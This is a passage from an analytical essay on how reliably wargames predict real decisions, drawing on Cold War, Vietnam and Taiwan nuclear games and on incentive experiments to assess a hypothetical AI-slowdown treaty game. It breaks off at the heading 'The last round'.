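Curry has spent years collecting declassified wargames and looking for their mistakes. In Cold War rulebooks published between 1976 and 1984, he found that the chance of success for apparently the same tank shot ranged from 6% to 96%. For an anti-tank missile, the range was 26% to 83%. He didn't check these figures against real combat, but most of them must have been wrong.

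Curry also argues that the games missed a serious weakness in the Soviet army. Until the mid-1970s, its divisions had so few trucks that an attack on Western Europe would have run out of supplies in about three days if NATO had fought back. He noticed this while playing a hobby game, and none of the professional games he could examine had allowed for it. Most of the other professional games are still secret or lost, so some of them may have allowed for it.

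More recent games have needed large corrections too. *Ukraine 2023* (2023), a post on a wargaming history blog, describes a game about a battle between American and Russian troops, written at the US Army's Fort Leavenworth in 2020. After the full-scale war in Ukraine began, the game's rules changed considerably and its Russian units became much weaker.

These are mistakes about equipment, not about what people would decide, but players base their decisions on such numbers. Firm B's team would probably hide its chips if the fact book gave inspectors a 6% chance of finding them, but probably not if it gave them a 96% chance.

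It can also be hard to tell whether a game was wrong. Curry discusses a 2003 board game about Ukraine in which Russia deploys perhaps 150,000 troops and NATO immediately sends as many. In 2020, he called its assumptions about scale completely wrong, because the fighting since 2014 had mostly involved small units. Two years later, Russia invaded with roughly that many troops, though NATO sent no army to meet them.

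### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games of the 1960s are stronger evidence than Nimitz's remark because their organisers recorded the results before the real events took place. One, SIGMA I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April 1964 with three teams of about 15 players, according to the archive's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Its main question was whether bombing North Vietnam could save South Vietnam.

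Ford, a CIA officer who was there, recalls the outcome in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. Despite heavy bombing, the North was still increasing its pressure on the South. The American team could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game. They ran it again in September with more senior players, and the result was similarly depressing.

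*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports the same pattern in all the games from 1962 to 1967, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. The 1962 game had already produced the warning that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time". The American players chose to bomb and the North Vietnamese side held out, as the two governments later did. But the games seem to have had little effect on American policy.

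This is about the best evidence the historical record offers, but the control team ruled on the effects of the bombing, so the conclusion that bombing would fail came partly from its own judgement. In the 1966 game, the American players and the control team were still arguing about whether bombing would work. LeMay was right that the result depended on the people running the game, though he had an obvious interest in defending air power.

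Officials had also reached the same conclusion without a game. In March 1964 a group of intelligence officers from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA reported that bombing wouldn't work and that the North would answer escalation with escalation. Intelligence officers then played on several of the teams in April, so the game was hardly an independent check on their view. Two CIA players thought many aspects of the game were unrealistic and complained that it had seriously underestimated the effect of American public opinion. Schneider and Ganz credit the games with stressing public opinion, and the final report did stress it, but these two players evidently thought the play itself had not.

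The Hoover Institution makes the bolder claim that the games accurately predicted the dates on which the United States would start its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang. But the control team sets the calendar in a game like this. By September 1964, senior officials already expected to start bombing early in the new year, and some of the government's most senior people played in that month's game. A close match on dates may show only that officials knew their own plans.

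### Why remembered successes mislead

People mainly retell the wargames that came true. If armed forces played a thousand games, and each had a 2% chance of closely resembling some later event by luck, about twenty would look prophetic. A book about those twenty would be persuasive even if wargames had no forecasting value.

Green's 2002 paper opens with the story of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that had its executives role-play the managers of competing generators. The role-play went so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, and that the company had suffered for ignoring it. But a company that ignored a role-play and turned out to be right would have had little reason to tell anyone.

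Selection can also hide successes. If a game warns of an attack and the government strengthens its defences in time, the attack may never come, and the game will look like a false alarm. Because of selection bias, famous examples can't show how often wargames are right, though the bias doesn't prove that wargames forecast badly.

To do that, researchers would need to choose the games without knowing how well they had matched real decisions, and count the failures too. Green counted the failures, including the six groups out of ten that got the telephone takeover wrong. Curry wants researchers to do something similar with a large sample of old professional games, especially political ones. Organisers of games about an AI slowdown could make this much easier for their successors by publishing every team's decisions now, before anyone knows what the real governments and firms will do.

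## Do people play as they would act if the stakes were real?

The students in Green's role-plays often made the same decision as the real parties, although none of them stood to lose a job, a company or a war. So a game can be informative without real stakes. But players in the slowdown game have to imagine far more than a dispute over nurses' pay, and their choices don't kill anyone, remove anyone from office or make anyone rich.

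Rubel thinks players are more aggressive than they would be if real lives were at stake. He adds that they have no subordinates to object to their orders. In Cold War games, the American side often lost its amphibious ships because players had left them in exposed positions, which real local commanders would have protested loudly. Players also know that the game will end, so they have no reason to save anything for afterward. In a ten-year game, State A's team might abandon the treaty in the final round because it won't face the consequences in year eleven.

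Without real stakes, players may try less hard or take more risks. They may also feel less of the greed, fear or pride that would move real decision-makers. Experimental economists have measured versions of all these effects, usually by paying some people according to their decisions and asking others to imagine being paid.

### Effort

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. It helped most with tasks where people do better simply by trying harder. In one study, people asked to recall 28 accounting checks remembered 12.0 when paid ten cents for each and 9.8 when paid a flat fee. But pay sometimes made performance worse. In another study, students predicting which of their peers had won honours could use a formula that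 was right 70% of the time. Those paid for accuracy tended to abandon the formula, and were right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for the rest.

Few of those studies used very large sums. For *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues therefore gave reasoning puzzles to 1,236 students in Nairobi and offered some of them a bonus worth more than a month's income. Students offered the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the puzzles than those offered an ordinary bonus of $1.30, but their performance was not better by a statistically significant amount in five of the six tasks. The 68 researchers whom the team asked to predict the results had expected an average improvement of 25%.

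Players with nothing at stake therefore probably don't reason much worse than they otherwise would. Lack of diligence is a bigger problem. Finding a loophole in a long treaty is slow, dull work, and Firm B's real lawyers would have months to do it and a fortune to gain, while the players representing the firm have an afternoon. Camerer and Hogarth note that volunteers tend to bring their own motivation, but an official whose boss told him to attend may not. Players can also lose interest halfway through, which Rubel has seen happen when the control team forbids reasonable moves and the players turn cynical.

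### Real and imaginary gambles

The best evidence on risk comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). They gave people ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safe gamble four times and then switch, so anyone who picked it more often was being cautious. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes paying real money and sometimes keeping the prizes hypothetical.

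With the small cash prizes, 40% of people picked the safe gamble at least six times. That share stayed at 40% when the prizes were 20 times larger but imaginary, and rose to 62% when they were real. At 90 times the original prizes, people made an average of 7.2 safe choices for cash and 5.3 for imaginary money.

Critics showed that the effect was exaggerated because people had always faced the small gambles before the large cash ones. Holt and Laury responded in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005) by giving 168 students one version each. Multiplying the cash prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7. Multiplying the imaginary prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

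If players respond to imaginary deaths as people respond to imaginary money, raising the death toll in the fact book from a thousand to a million may hardly affect how much risk they take. Organisers may therefore be wrong to hope that a grim enough scenario will make players careful.

Crises are mostly about avoiding losses, and the lack of real stakes seems to affect choices about losses too. Laury and Holt found that with imaginary money, more than half of the people who were cautious about gains gambled when they faced losses. Real money made this much less common. A team that risks everything to rescue a failing position may therefore be taking a gamble that a real government would not.

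The experiments suggest that players will be too willing to gamble, but it doesn't follow that they will defect too readily. If State A has good evidence that State B is cheating, staying in the treaty may be the riskier choice, and a cautious president might leave. The analyst still has to work out which choice is riskier for each actor.

I expect the direction of this effect to carry over to a real crisis, but not its size. People in these experiments knew the exact odds, decided alone and could win a few hundred dollars at most. A president argues with advisers, gambles partly with other people's lives and rarely knows the odds.

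### Pride and temptation

Economists study pride with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down low offers, giving up money to punish unfairness. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and designed it to encourage low offers so that there would be enough to study. When the sum was about a month's income, people still refused more than a quarter of the offers. When it was about a year's income, they refused one offer out of 24. With so few offers, the true refusal rate for the largest sum could be as high as one in five, but people clearly became less willing to give up money out of pride as the sums grew.

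*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that larger sums had almost no effect on the share people offered, though they made people slightly less generous when the other player could not refuse. The analysis covered only offers, not refusals, so it neither confirms nor overturns the Indian result about pride.

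Suppose State A threatens to cut off State B's chip supply unless State B accepts humiliating inspections. The players for State B can refuse without harm to themselves, while a real government might accept the inspections to save its economy. A game could easily make State B look more defiant than it would be, unless its real leader would lose office by giving in.

Real money can tempt people to act less kindly than they say they would. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it to spare a stranger a series of painful electric shocks. Whatever they kept might be multiplied up to tenfold. They believed they were watching the shocks live, but the videos were recordings. On average they kept £12.52. Another 26 people, who only read about the situation and said what they would do, kept an average of £1.53 in imaginary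 money. In a separate survey, 74% of respondents predicted that people would be kinder when the shocks were real.

Part of that gap may come from the format, since the readers answered a short written question while the others made 20 decisions in a laboratory. Real stakes also don't always make people more selfish or ruthless. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* describes an experiment in which people could shock one mouse to spare five. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did in the real one. Colman (2019) replied that he and two colleagues had found the opposite pattern when the harm was a lost meal for children in an orphanage.

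Large sums of real money don't eliminate cooperation either. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists secretly chose to split a jackpot or steal it. If one stole, the thief took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analyses 574 of these decisions, with an average jackpot of over $20,000. Contestants chose to split 53% of the time, even though stealing never paid less. The rate fell as the jackpots grew but levelled off at about 45%.

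### Which way the error runs

A game reduces the reward for defection as well as the penalty. If it shrank both in the same proportion, players would still make the same choice as the real actors. If it shrinks one more than the other, their choices may differ.

Players who feel the stakes less than a real decision-maker would can end up cheating either less or more. Suppose Firm B's chief executive has a 70% chance of getting away with secret training, for a gain of 10, and a 30% chance of getting caught, for a loss of 20. Her expected gain of 7 exceeds her expected loss of 6, so she cheats. A player who feels a tenth of the gain and a fifth of the loss weighs 0.7 against 1.2 and stays honest. If the loss from getting caught is 30 instead, the real executive weighs 7 against 9 and stays honest, but a player who feels a fifth of the gain and a tenth of the loss weighs 1.4 against 0.9 and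 cheats. When both feelings are this weak, a wish to make the game more interesting could also decide the choice.

I think someone playing the chief executive is more likely to cheat too little than too much, at least when detection is unlikely. A real chief executive would personally gain an enormous amount, and the electric shock experiment suggests that people underestimate how strongly real money would tempt them. If cheating carried a serious risk of prison, the player could well cheat more than a real executive would, because the player isn't risking prison.

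It is harder to judge how realistically someone plays a head of state. The player doesn't face sanctions, war or the next election, which makes it too easy to withdraw on a whim. But the player also doesn't feel the fear that State B is about to gain a decisive lead, which is one of the main reasons a real leader might break the treaty. A game could therefore produce too many careless withdrawals and too few driven by fear. These errors might offset each other and leave the total looking about right, which is another reason to record why each team defected.

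The inspector's stakes are the easiest to overlook. In a game, a player who finds a hidden cluster of chips risks nothing by reporting it, so most would. A real inspector might be risking a career, a friendship with the host government or a family's safety, and someone might have offered a bribe. Unless the organisers build these pressures in, the game will probably make inspection look more reliable than it is. Firm B's team may then follow the rules for fear of an inspector who, in reality, would have kept quiet.

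### What players do have at stake

Defenders of wargames reply that players have real stakes of their own. They become absorbed in their roles, they have limited time, and their colleagues are watching. Perla and McGrady's theory of synthetic experience depends on this absorption.

Some evidence supports the reply. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which people's pupils widened more for a memory question worth five cents than for one worth a single cent. People answered 55% of the five-cent questions correctly and only 18% of the others, so they can care about very small rewards. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that the more context they added to the imaginary version of their task, the closer people's choices came to what others had done for real. A day in a team room with maps, messages and opponents supplies far more context than a paragraph in a questionnaire.

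Players can care about a game without caring about what the real actor cares about. The economist Vernon Smith, whom Camerer and Hogarth quote, accepted that role-play instructions could get people to value a goal, but expected such values to be "weak, erratic" and easily outweighed. Camerer and Hogarth add that participants may also want to look clever, amuse the others or please the experimenter. They think these motives explain why people appear both bolder and more generous when the money is imaginary.

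An audience creates the same difficulty. The *Golden Balls* researchers point out that a contestant might split to avoid looking like a jerk on television, or steal to avoid looking like a sucker. Most, but not all, of the studies they cite found that people behave more considerately when others are watching. This could distort secret cheating in particular, because players know that everyone will read their orders at the debrief, whereas Firm B's real executives would decide behind closed doors among people who share their interests. A diplomat playing in front of her future employers also has a reason to protect her own reputation rather than State B's.

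Organisers could test how much the stakes matter by paying some teams and not others. Firm B's players might earn money for every advance they made and lose it all if caught cheating. If paid teams cheated much more or much less often than unpaid ones, the analyst would know that the result depended on the stakes. If both groups cheated about equally often, that would be mildly reassuring, but no prize the organisers could afford would tempt players as much as owning the world's leading AI company.

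### Strain

Stress is a separate problem because it can change how people decide even if their aims stay the same. Rubel quotes Arleigh Burke, an American admiral who commanded destroyers in the Second World War, as saying that nobody can "duplicate the strain that a commander is under" when making a decision in combat.

Pressure can make people try harder, but it can also make them perform worse. Camerer and Hogarth report that professional basketball players sink a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. In two experiments, people took longer to solve puzzles that needed an unorthodox idea when they were paid for the answer. A real cabinet might therefore miss a way out of a crisis that relaxed wargame players would find.

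To create part of the strain, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is an American president who learns of an incoming nuclear attack. Princeton University says they ran it in late 2021 with students and Washington policy professionals. According to the researchers' summary, the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. The participants knew that no missile was coming, so if they still struggled, a real president would probably find the decision at least as hard. But that doesn't tell us what the president would choose. The simulation also ends before the player has to live with the decision. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reporter who tried it says it stops when a military aide displays the launch codes.

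Virtual reality can simulate alarms and a countdown, but not three weeks of bad sleep or fear for one's own children. How much the missing stress matters depends on the decision. Firm B's board could approve a secret data centre in a calm meeting after months of thought, and a game without that stress may represent the meeting fairly well. The same game is a much poorer guide to what State A's president would do on the fourth night after inspectors found the chips.

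## Are players too reluctant to escalate, or too ready?

On that fourth night, State A's president might consider bombing the data centre where Firm B hid its chips. A player in the same position could be more reluctant than a real president to give the order, or more willing. The best evidence comes from games about nuclear war, which American officials and experts have played since the 1950s. Officials almost never used nuclear weapons in the Cold War games, but experts used them in more than half of the games in a recent series about a war over Taiwan.

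### Two games out of 26

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined the archival records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. The players included diplomats, military officers and civilian nuclear strategists. They used nuclear weapons in only two games. They held back whether or not their opponent had nuclear weapons, and even when a strike would have helped on the battlefield. In the two exceptions, American troops were facing serious defeat, and the players regretted the decision afterwards.

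Pauly also looked for the reasons players gave. In 12 games they feared retaliation. In nine they saw no military need for nuclear weapons, often because conventional weapons would work better, and in eight they worried about reputation. Players raised ethical arguments in three games and worried about setting a precedent in one.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, praises the archival work but finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON 72, for example, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in such a limited fight, and also that nobody could promise the conflict wouldn't escalate. Pauly coded this only as fear of retaliation. Ludvik also points out that most of the reasons for restraint never appeared alone. Fear of retaliation was the sole reason in five games, and lack of military need in one, the SIGMA game of April 1964. The records therefore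 can't show whether concern for reputation alone would have stopped anyone.

A bigger problem is that Pauly's appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. The 24 games without nuclear use are evidence of restraint only if the players had some reason to use nuclear weapons, and such short descriptions don't show whether they did. The earliest scenario, for example, is listed as a "Poland crisis". NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 or occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968. If the Polish game resembled those events, it's no surprise that nobody used nuclear weapons.

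In at least one game, DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still couldn't see how bombing would prevent further attacks. We can probably learn more about restraint from that game than from several uneventful ones.

### Two Cold War Games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes two rival games, both called the Cold War Game, that separate groups of researchers at RAND built in the mid-1950s.

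RAND's mathematicians hoped to develop a game that could test real strategies, so they kept the players' judgement out of it as far as they could. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought of a player as "something like an analogue computer". The players jointly ran 19 countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, on boards that everyone could see. A table listed the percentages of capital, population and military forces lost in a hydrogen bomb attack. In one session the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and the player running an imaginary Middle East then occupied both. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time.

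RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous and made their own, the free-form game that Goldhamer and Speier later wrote about. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took a month and included three senior State Department officers. Specialists on each country sent written moves to the referees, while a committee called Nature added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the games. W. P. Davison, who summarised the games for RAND, recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

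Emery attributes the difference to realism. In his view, the social scientists' game engaged the players' emotions, and their moral sense restrained them, though they never spoke in moral terms. The mathematicians' players saw only percentages. Emery argues that self-interest alone can't explain the contrast, because it should have restrained both groups.

But the mathematicians' rules gave a selfish player the same incentive to strike first as in a nuclear crisis. According to their table, an attack could destroy 50% of the target's capital if nobody had hit the attacker that year, but only 30% if somebody had. A player who struck first could therefore weaken the reply, unless the reply was at the most destructive level, which did the same damage either way.

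The social scientists' rules favoured caution. Referees could reject a move as unreasonable for the country making it, and every team except the American one had to do what it thought its real government would do. An expert playing the Soviet side who expected Moscow to avoid nuclear war in 1955 therefore had to avoid it in the game.

Emery accepts that the players in the mathematicians' game may have been uninterested or testing the limits of the game. He also thinks it at least as plausible that self-interest restrained the social scientists. The two games differed in their players, rules and instructions, so their results can't show that emotion was the cause. Researchers could test Emery's idea by giving every group the same rules and changing only how they describe the damage. In the slowdown game, some teams might read only that a strike on Firm B's data centre would cut its computing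 power by 40%, while others would also read about the 300 people on the night shift.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The largest recent series of games comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Confronting Armageddon*, Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024) report on 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players were experts from government, the armed forces, universities and think tanks. They commanded the Chinese, American and Japanese forces in the region, and probability tables determined the results of battles.

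Teams used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 games. China used them first in seven and the United States in one. These figures apparently exclude the weapons that two China teams exploded high in the atmosphere at the start of the war to disable electronics.

China usually did well at first, but by the third to fifth week it had lost so many landing ships that its troops on Taiwan were running out of supplies. Twelve of the 15 China teams reached this point, and many feared that defeat could end Communist Party rule. Seven of the twelve decided to "gamble for resurrection", taking a huge risk because the alternative already looked ruinous, and typically fired between 12 and 30 nuclear weapons. The American team that used nuclear weapons first had suffered heavy but normal early losses and wrongly thought it was losing.

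What followed depended largely on how the Americans responded:

| American response to Chinese first use | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked Chinese cities, or targets inside them | 3 | All-out nuclear war |
| Attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the pre-war situation |

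The researchers also varied whether American forces could bomb the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. Bombing the mainland didn't provoke nuclear use, and having low-yield weapons made only a marginal difference. But the series included only two or three games for each of the six combinations of these conditions, so it could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

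Matthew Cancian (2025), one of the researchers, adds in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that the extent of the escalation surprised him and his colleagues. The seven China teams knew that the United States could devastate their country but escalated anyway. It made no difference to them whether the United States could retaliate with 300 warheads or 1,000.

If the Taiwan games and Pauly's 26 games had the same underlying rate of nuclear use, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 500. Much of the gap may come from the design of the Taiwan games. The players were military commanders, who could only recommend nuclear use to their national leaders. The control team told them those leaders would deal with the moral and political questions. The control team also played the leaders, and secretly approved every request so that the researchers could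 study as many nuclear wars as possible.

The eight games therefore show how often commanders asked for nuclear weapons, and the researchers warn against reading this as the probability of nuclear use in a real war. They expect that political leaders would hold commanders back more often. If real leaders had approved one request in four, about two of the 15 wars would have gone nuclear, or 13%, which is not far from the 8% in Pauly's games. One in four is only an illustration, but it shows how much of the difference could come from a single decision by the organisers.

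Nuclear weapons were used in ten games across the two series, and each time the side that used them first was facing serious defeat or believed it was. Cold War officials may have launched so rarely partly because their scenarios seldom put them in that position, whereas the Taiwan game's battle tables put China there in four games out of five.

### Two accounts of Proud Prophet

In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, took part in a secret game called Proud Prophet. Accounts of the game conflict, but people often cite it as proof that nobody can control a nuclear war once it starts.

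The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Nuclear War Games* summarises a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. In its account, the players fought one war over several days. The Soviet side attacked Germany with chemical and biological weapons, and NATO replied with small nuclear weapons, which people believed could keep a war limited. Each side then escalated a little further, and the players became "genuinely angry". The war destroyed Paris, London and every major German and Polish city, although the players had taken care to spare European Russia and the continental United States.

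Another blog post, *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, quotes an account based on the memories of Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who took part in the game. In that account, the players tried many scenarios over two weeks, with and without China or Britain in the war. All of them ended with the United States, Russia and Europe destroyed, and at least half a billion people died in the opening salvo.

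The two versions may partly fit together. The first describes a stage at which the fighting was still mostly "tactical", so the American and Russian homelands could have been destroyed later. But one war that got out of hand is much weaker evidence than a series in which every war did. If there was such a series, an analyst would want to know why the opening made no difference. Perhaps nuclear war is that hard to stop, or every run used the same war plans, or the control team kept making the same rulings. In the Taiwan games, five of the eight nuclear wars stopped short of an all-out exchange.

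Proud Prophet also poses a problem for Emery's theory that strong feelings made the RAND players careful. The Proud Prophet players had strong feelings too, but theirs seem to have made surrender harder. A realistic game might make players afraid of what they could do, or furious about the other side's last move.

### Why officials held back

The simplest explanation for the Cold War results is that officials held back in games because they would have held back in reality. *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) quotes participants in games about Berlin held during the 1961 crisis. Schelling, who ran them, remembered "how extraordinarily difficult it was to make the crisis continue". Carl Kaysen, a player, said that whatever Schelling fed into the game, "we damped it down". During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed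 how realistic Schelling's games were. In both the games and the real crises, American officials looked for ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

But others were watching those officials, and an officer who proposed killing millions of people might look reckless to the superiors who would decide on his next post. Pauly found that officials were more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, but that could be because the officials understood nuclear war better or because they had careers to protect.

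A real president's advisers are also watched by colleagues, but the audience in a game distorts play because it rewards different behaviour. In a game, restraint is usually the respectable choice, whereas in a real war that the country is losing, colleagues might think worse of an adviser who seems weak. Organisers could check for this effect by also asking each player privately, before the team discussion, what they would do. If players often said privately that they would strike but then argued against it in front of the team, the audience would probably be part of the reason for their restraint.

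Private answers would also help resolve a disagreement about ethics. The records contain few moral arguments, which Ludvik takes as evidence that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. Emery replies that defence experts treated moral talk as unprofessional, so they kept their moral concerns to themselves. He cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who found that scientists at an American nuclear weapons laboratory worried about ethics privately and each assumed that the others didn't.

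Players' motives matter when they show restraint, just as they do when they defect. Suppose State A's players decide not to bomb State B's data centre only because State B could bomb theirs. If State A later gets a good air defence system, they lose that reason for restraint, whereas players who refused because they didn't want to kill the night staff would still refuse.

### Why players escalated

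Escalation in a game may reflect a pressure that real leaders would feel too. The China teams had a recognisable reason to gamble, and they mostly did so in the third to fifth week, when defeat was close. If they had just wanted to see a nuclear war, they could have started one in the first week. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because those weeks were also six to ten turns into the game, when players may have become impatient for a decision.

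Some organisers decide in advance that nuclear weapons will be used. NATO held Able Archer 83 to practise releasing them. In the National Security Archive's account, commanders receive permission for limited strikes and then for more, but that doesn't show whether NATO's governments would have agreed. The exercises in *Over the Brink* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security, began with a scripted Chinese nuclear strike. That is a reasonable way to study how the United States might respond, but those games don't count as cases in which China chose to use nuclear weapons. Michaels thinks players who used nuclear weapons in games often did so because the designers had stretched the scenario to suit a client.

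A narrow question can push players in the same direction. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (2026) describes an exercise in which 15 players advised the Chinese and American leaders. The exercise was meant to show when each side would use nuclear weapons first, how far the fighting could escalate, and what the United States would need to prevail. Players who know they have come to discuss a limited nuclear war will probably spend less time looking for ways to avoid one. The Heritage Foundation concluded that a war over Taiwan would create strong pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially on the American side, but that both sides could keep the exchange limited. This conflicts with the CSIS and MIT series less than it seems to, because five in eight of the nuclear wars in that series also stayed limited. One exercise with that outcome is therefore weak evidence that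 such wars can be controlled.

Some players may also escalate because a quiet game is dull. This is easier when nothing real is at stake and players are expected to make a new move every turn. A real government can spend most of a crisis waiting, but a team that does nothing for two turns of a four-turn game has been inactive for half of it, and may feel obliged to give the organisers some action.

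Advisory roles add to the bias towards action. The China teams could recommend a strike believing that someone else would weigh the morality and politics. Someone making the final decision might have been more careful. Organisers could give one player the sole power to refuse, and record how often the advisers recommended a strike and how often that player agreed.

### What the absence of nuclear use since 1945 can settle

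No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Michaels treats this as a serious objection to scenarios in which leaders readily use nuclear weapons. He lists 13 wars and crises, or groups of them, that involved nuclear powers, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine. The United States lost in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed without using its own. He argues that anyone who writes a scenario with nuclear use should have to explain why leaders would decide differently this time.

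If each of the 13 crises had carried a 50% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them without any would be about one in 8,000. So the record rules out a rate like the one in the Taiwan games for nuclear crises in general. Smaller risks are much harder to rule out. If the chance had been 5% each time, the world would still have had about an even chance of getting through all 13.

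None of the 13 closely resembled the situation of the China teams either. Those teams were losing a large war against another nuclear power and thought their government might fall. A 50% risk of nuclear use in such a situation is consistent with the historical record if the situation is rare. Suppose a war of this kind has a 5% chance of breaking out in any decade, and half of such wars go nuclear. The risk per decade is then 2.5%, and the chance of eight decades without nuclear use is about 82%.

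Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, had a further reason not to dismiss unlikely scenarios. He once had his colleagues write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible to take seriously. Michaels answers that policy still has to rest on how governments have usually behaved. That is sensible advice for choosing the most likely case, but a treaty that has to last ten years must also survive the worst week of them, when usual behaviour is a poor guide to what governments will do.

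The absence of nuclear use is even weaker evidence about smaller steps. Governments have often imposed sanctions, sabotaged facilities and bombed targets with conventional weapons. A player or a real president who would never launch a nuclear missile may still be willing to damage Firm B's power supply.

### How these biases distort a verdict on stability

If players are too reluctant to escalate, the slowdown will look less likely to lead to violence than it is. For example, State A's team might find the hidden chips, send a stern note and ask for another inspection, when a real president might have bombed the site.

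The same reluctance can make the treaty look worse at preventing cheating. If Firm B's team sees that State A responds to everything with a note, it will learn that cheating has few consequences. Fear of a harsher response might have kept a real firm from cheating. A game with overly cautious players could therefore record too few attacks and too many hidden chips.

Players who are too ready to escalate will attack too often, and the organisers may conclude that the treaty leads to war. But if all the players expect State A to bomb at the first sign of cheating, Firm B's team may obey every rule out of fear, and the organisers will wrongly credit the inspections. An analyst who counts only the treaties that survive could miss both errors. Counting cheating, discovery and retaliation separately would make them easier to see.

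A scenario that forces a crisis can make collapse look too likely, even if the players behave exactly as real leaders would. Suppose the organisers begin every game with inspectors finding the hidden chips, and the treaty collapses in six games out of ten. If such a discovery has a 20% chance of happening during the ten years, this route to collapse adds only 12 percentage points to the risk, not 60. The 20% has to be estimated separately, because every game starts with the discovery.

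## What changes when players know what kind of story they are in?

When players read in a brief that inspectors have found hidden chips at Firm B, then unlike a real president, they know that the game's designer chose to put the chips there. They also know roughly when the game will end, and often who is running it and why. Many have read or watched stories about similar crises. All this can affect their decisions, even if they try to decide as the real actor would.

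### Guessing what the organisers want

People in a study usually try to work out its purpose. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that help them guess, such as the wording of an invitation or the questions on a form. Someone who has guessed the purpose may play along or resist. If the slowdown game's invitation comes from a group known for warning about AI races, State A's team may assume that the organisers hope to see the treaty collapse, although nobody has asked for that.

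Such cues are hard to remove completely. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results of Schneider's series of cyber wargames, in which each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a nuclear crisis. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command. The researchers generally advertised the game as one about an "international crisis", so that players wouldn't arrive expecting to use cyber weapons, but some advertisements mentioned new technologies.

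Even so, just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans for the more intense of the two scenarios. The researchers think these players already had an exaggerated faith in cyber weapons. But every team had received a handout on the subject, including those told they had no such weapon, and the handout could have suggested the idea. Running the game again without giving some teams the handout would show how much it mattered.

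### Reading the brief as a plot

Players know that organisers don't build games around uneventful years. Suppose real inspectors see 50 odd electricity readings a year and 49 turn out to be harmless, so a single odd reading is weak evidence of cheating. If State A's team finds one in its brief, it may reason that the organisers wouldn't have mentioned it unless it mattered, and put the chance of hidden chips at better than even. That is a sensible way to read a game brief, but it could lead the team to abandon the treaty over a reading that a real government would have recorded without acting on it.

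Many teams in the cyber series thought a port in the disputed region was important, although it appeared only in their background booklets. American players in particular struggled to see why a country would go to war over a region without a strategic asset, so the port may have helped them make sense of the plot.

Some teams also saved their cyber weapon for the second scenario. Among teams that had the weapon and no matching weakness of their own, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Schneider and colleagues suggest that players were thinking several moves ahead, as they might in a real crisis. But players who expected the plot to get worse would also have saved their best weapon. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because the second scenario was also much more dangerous.

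### The last round

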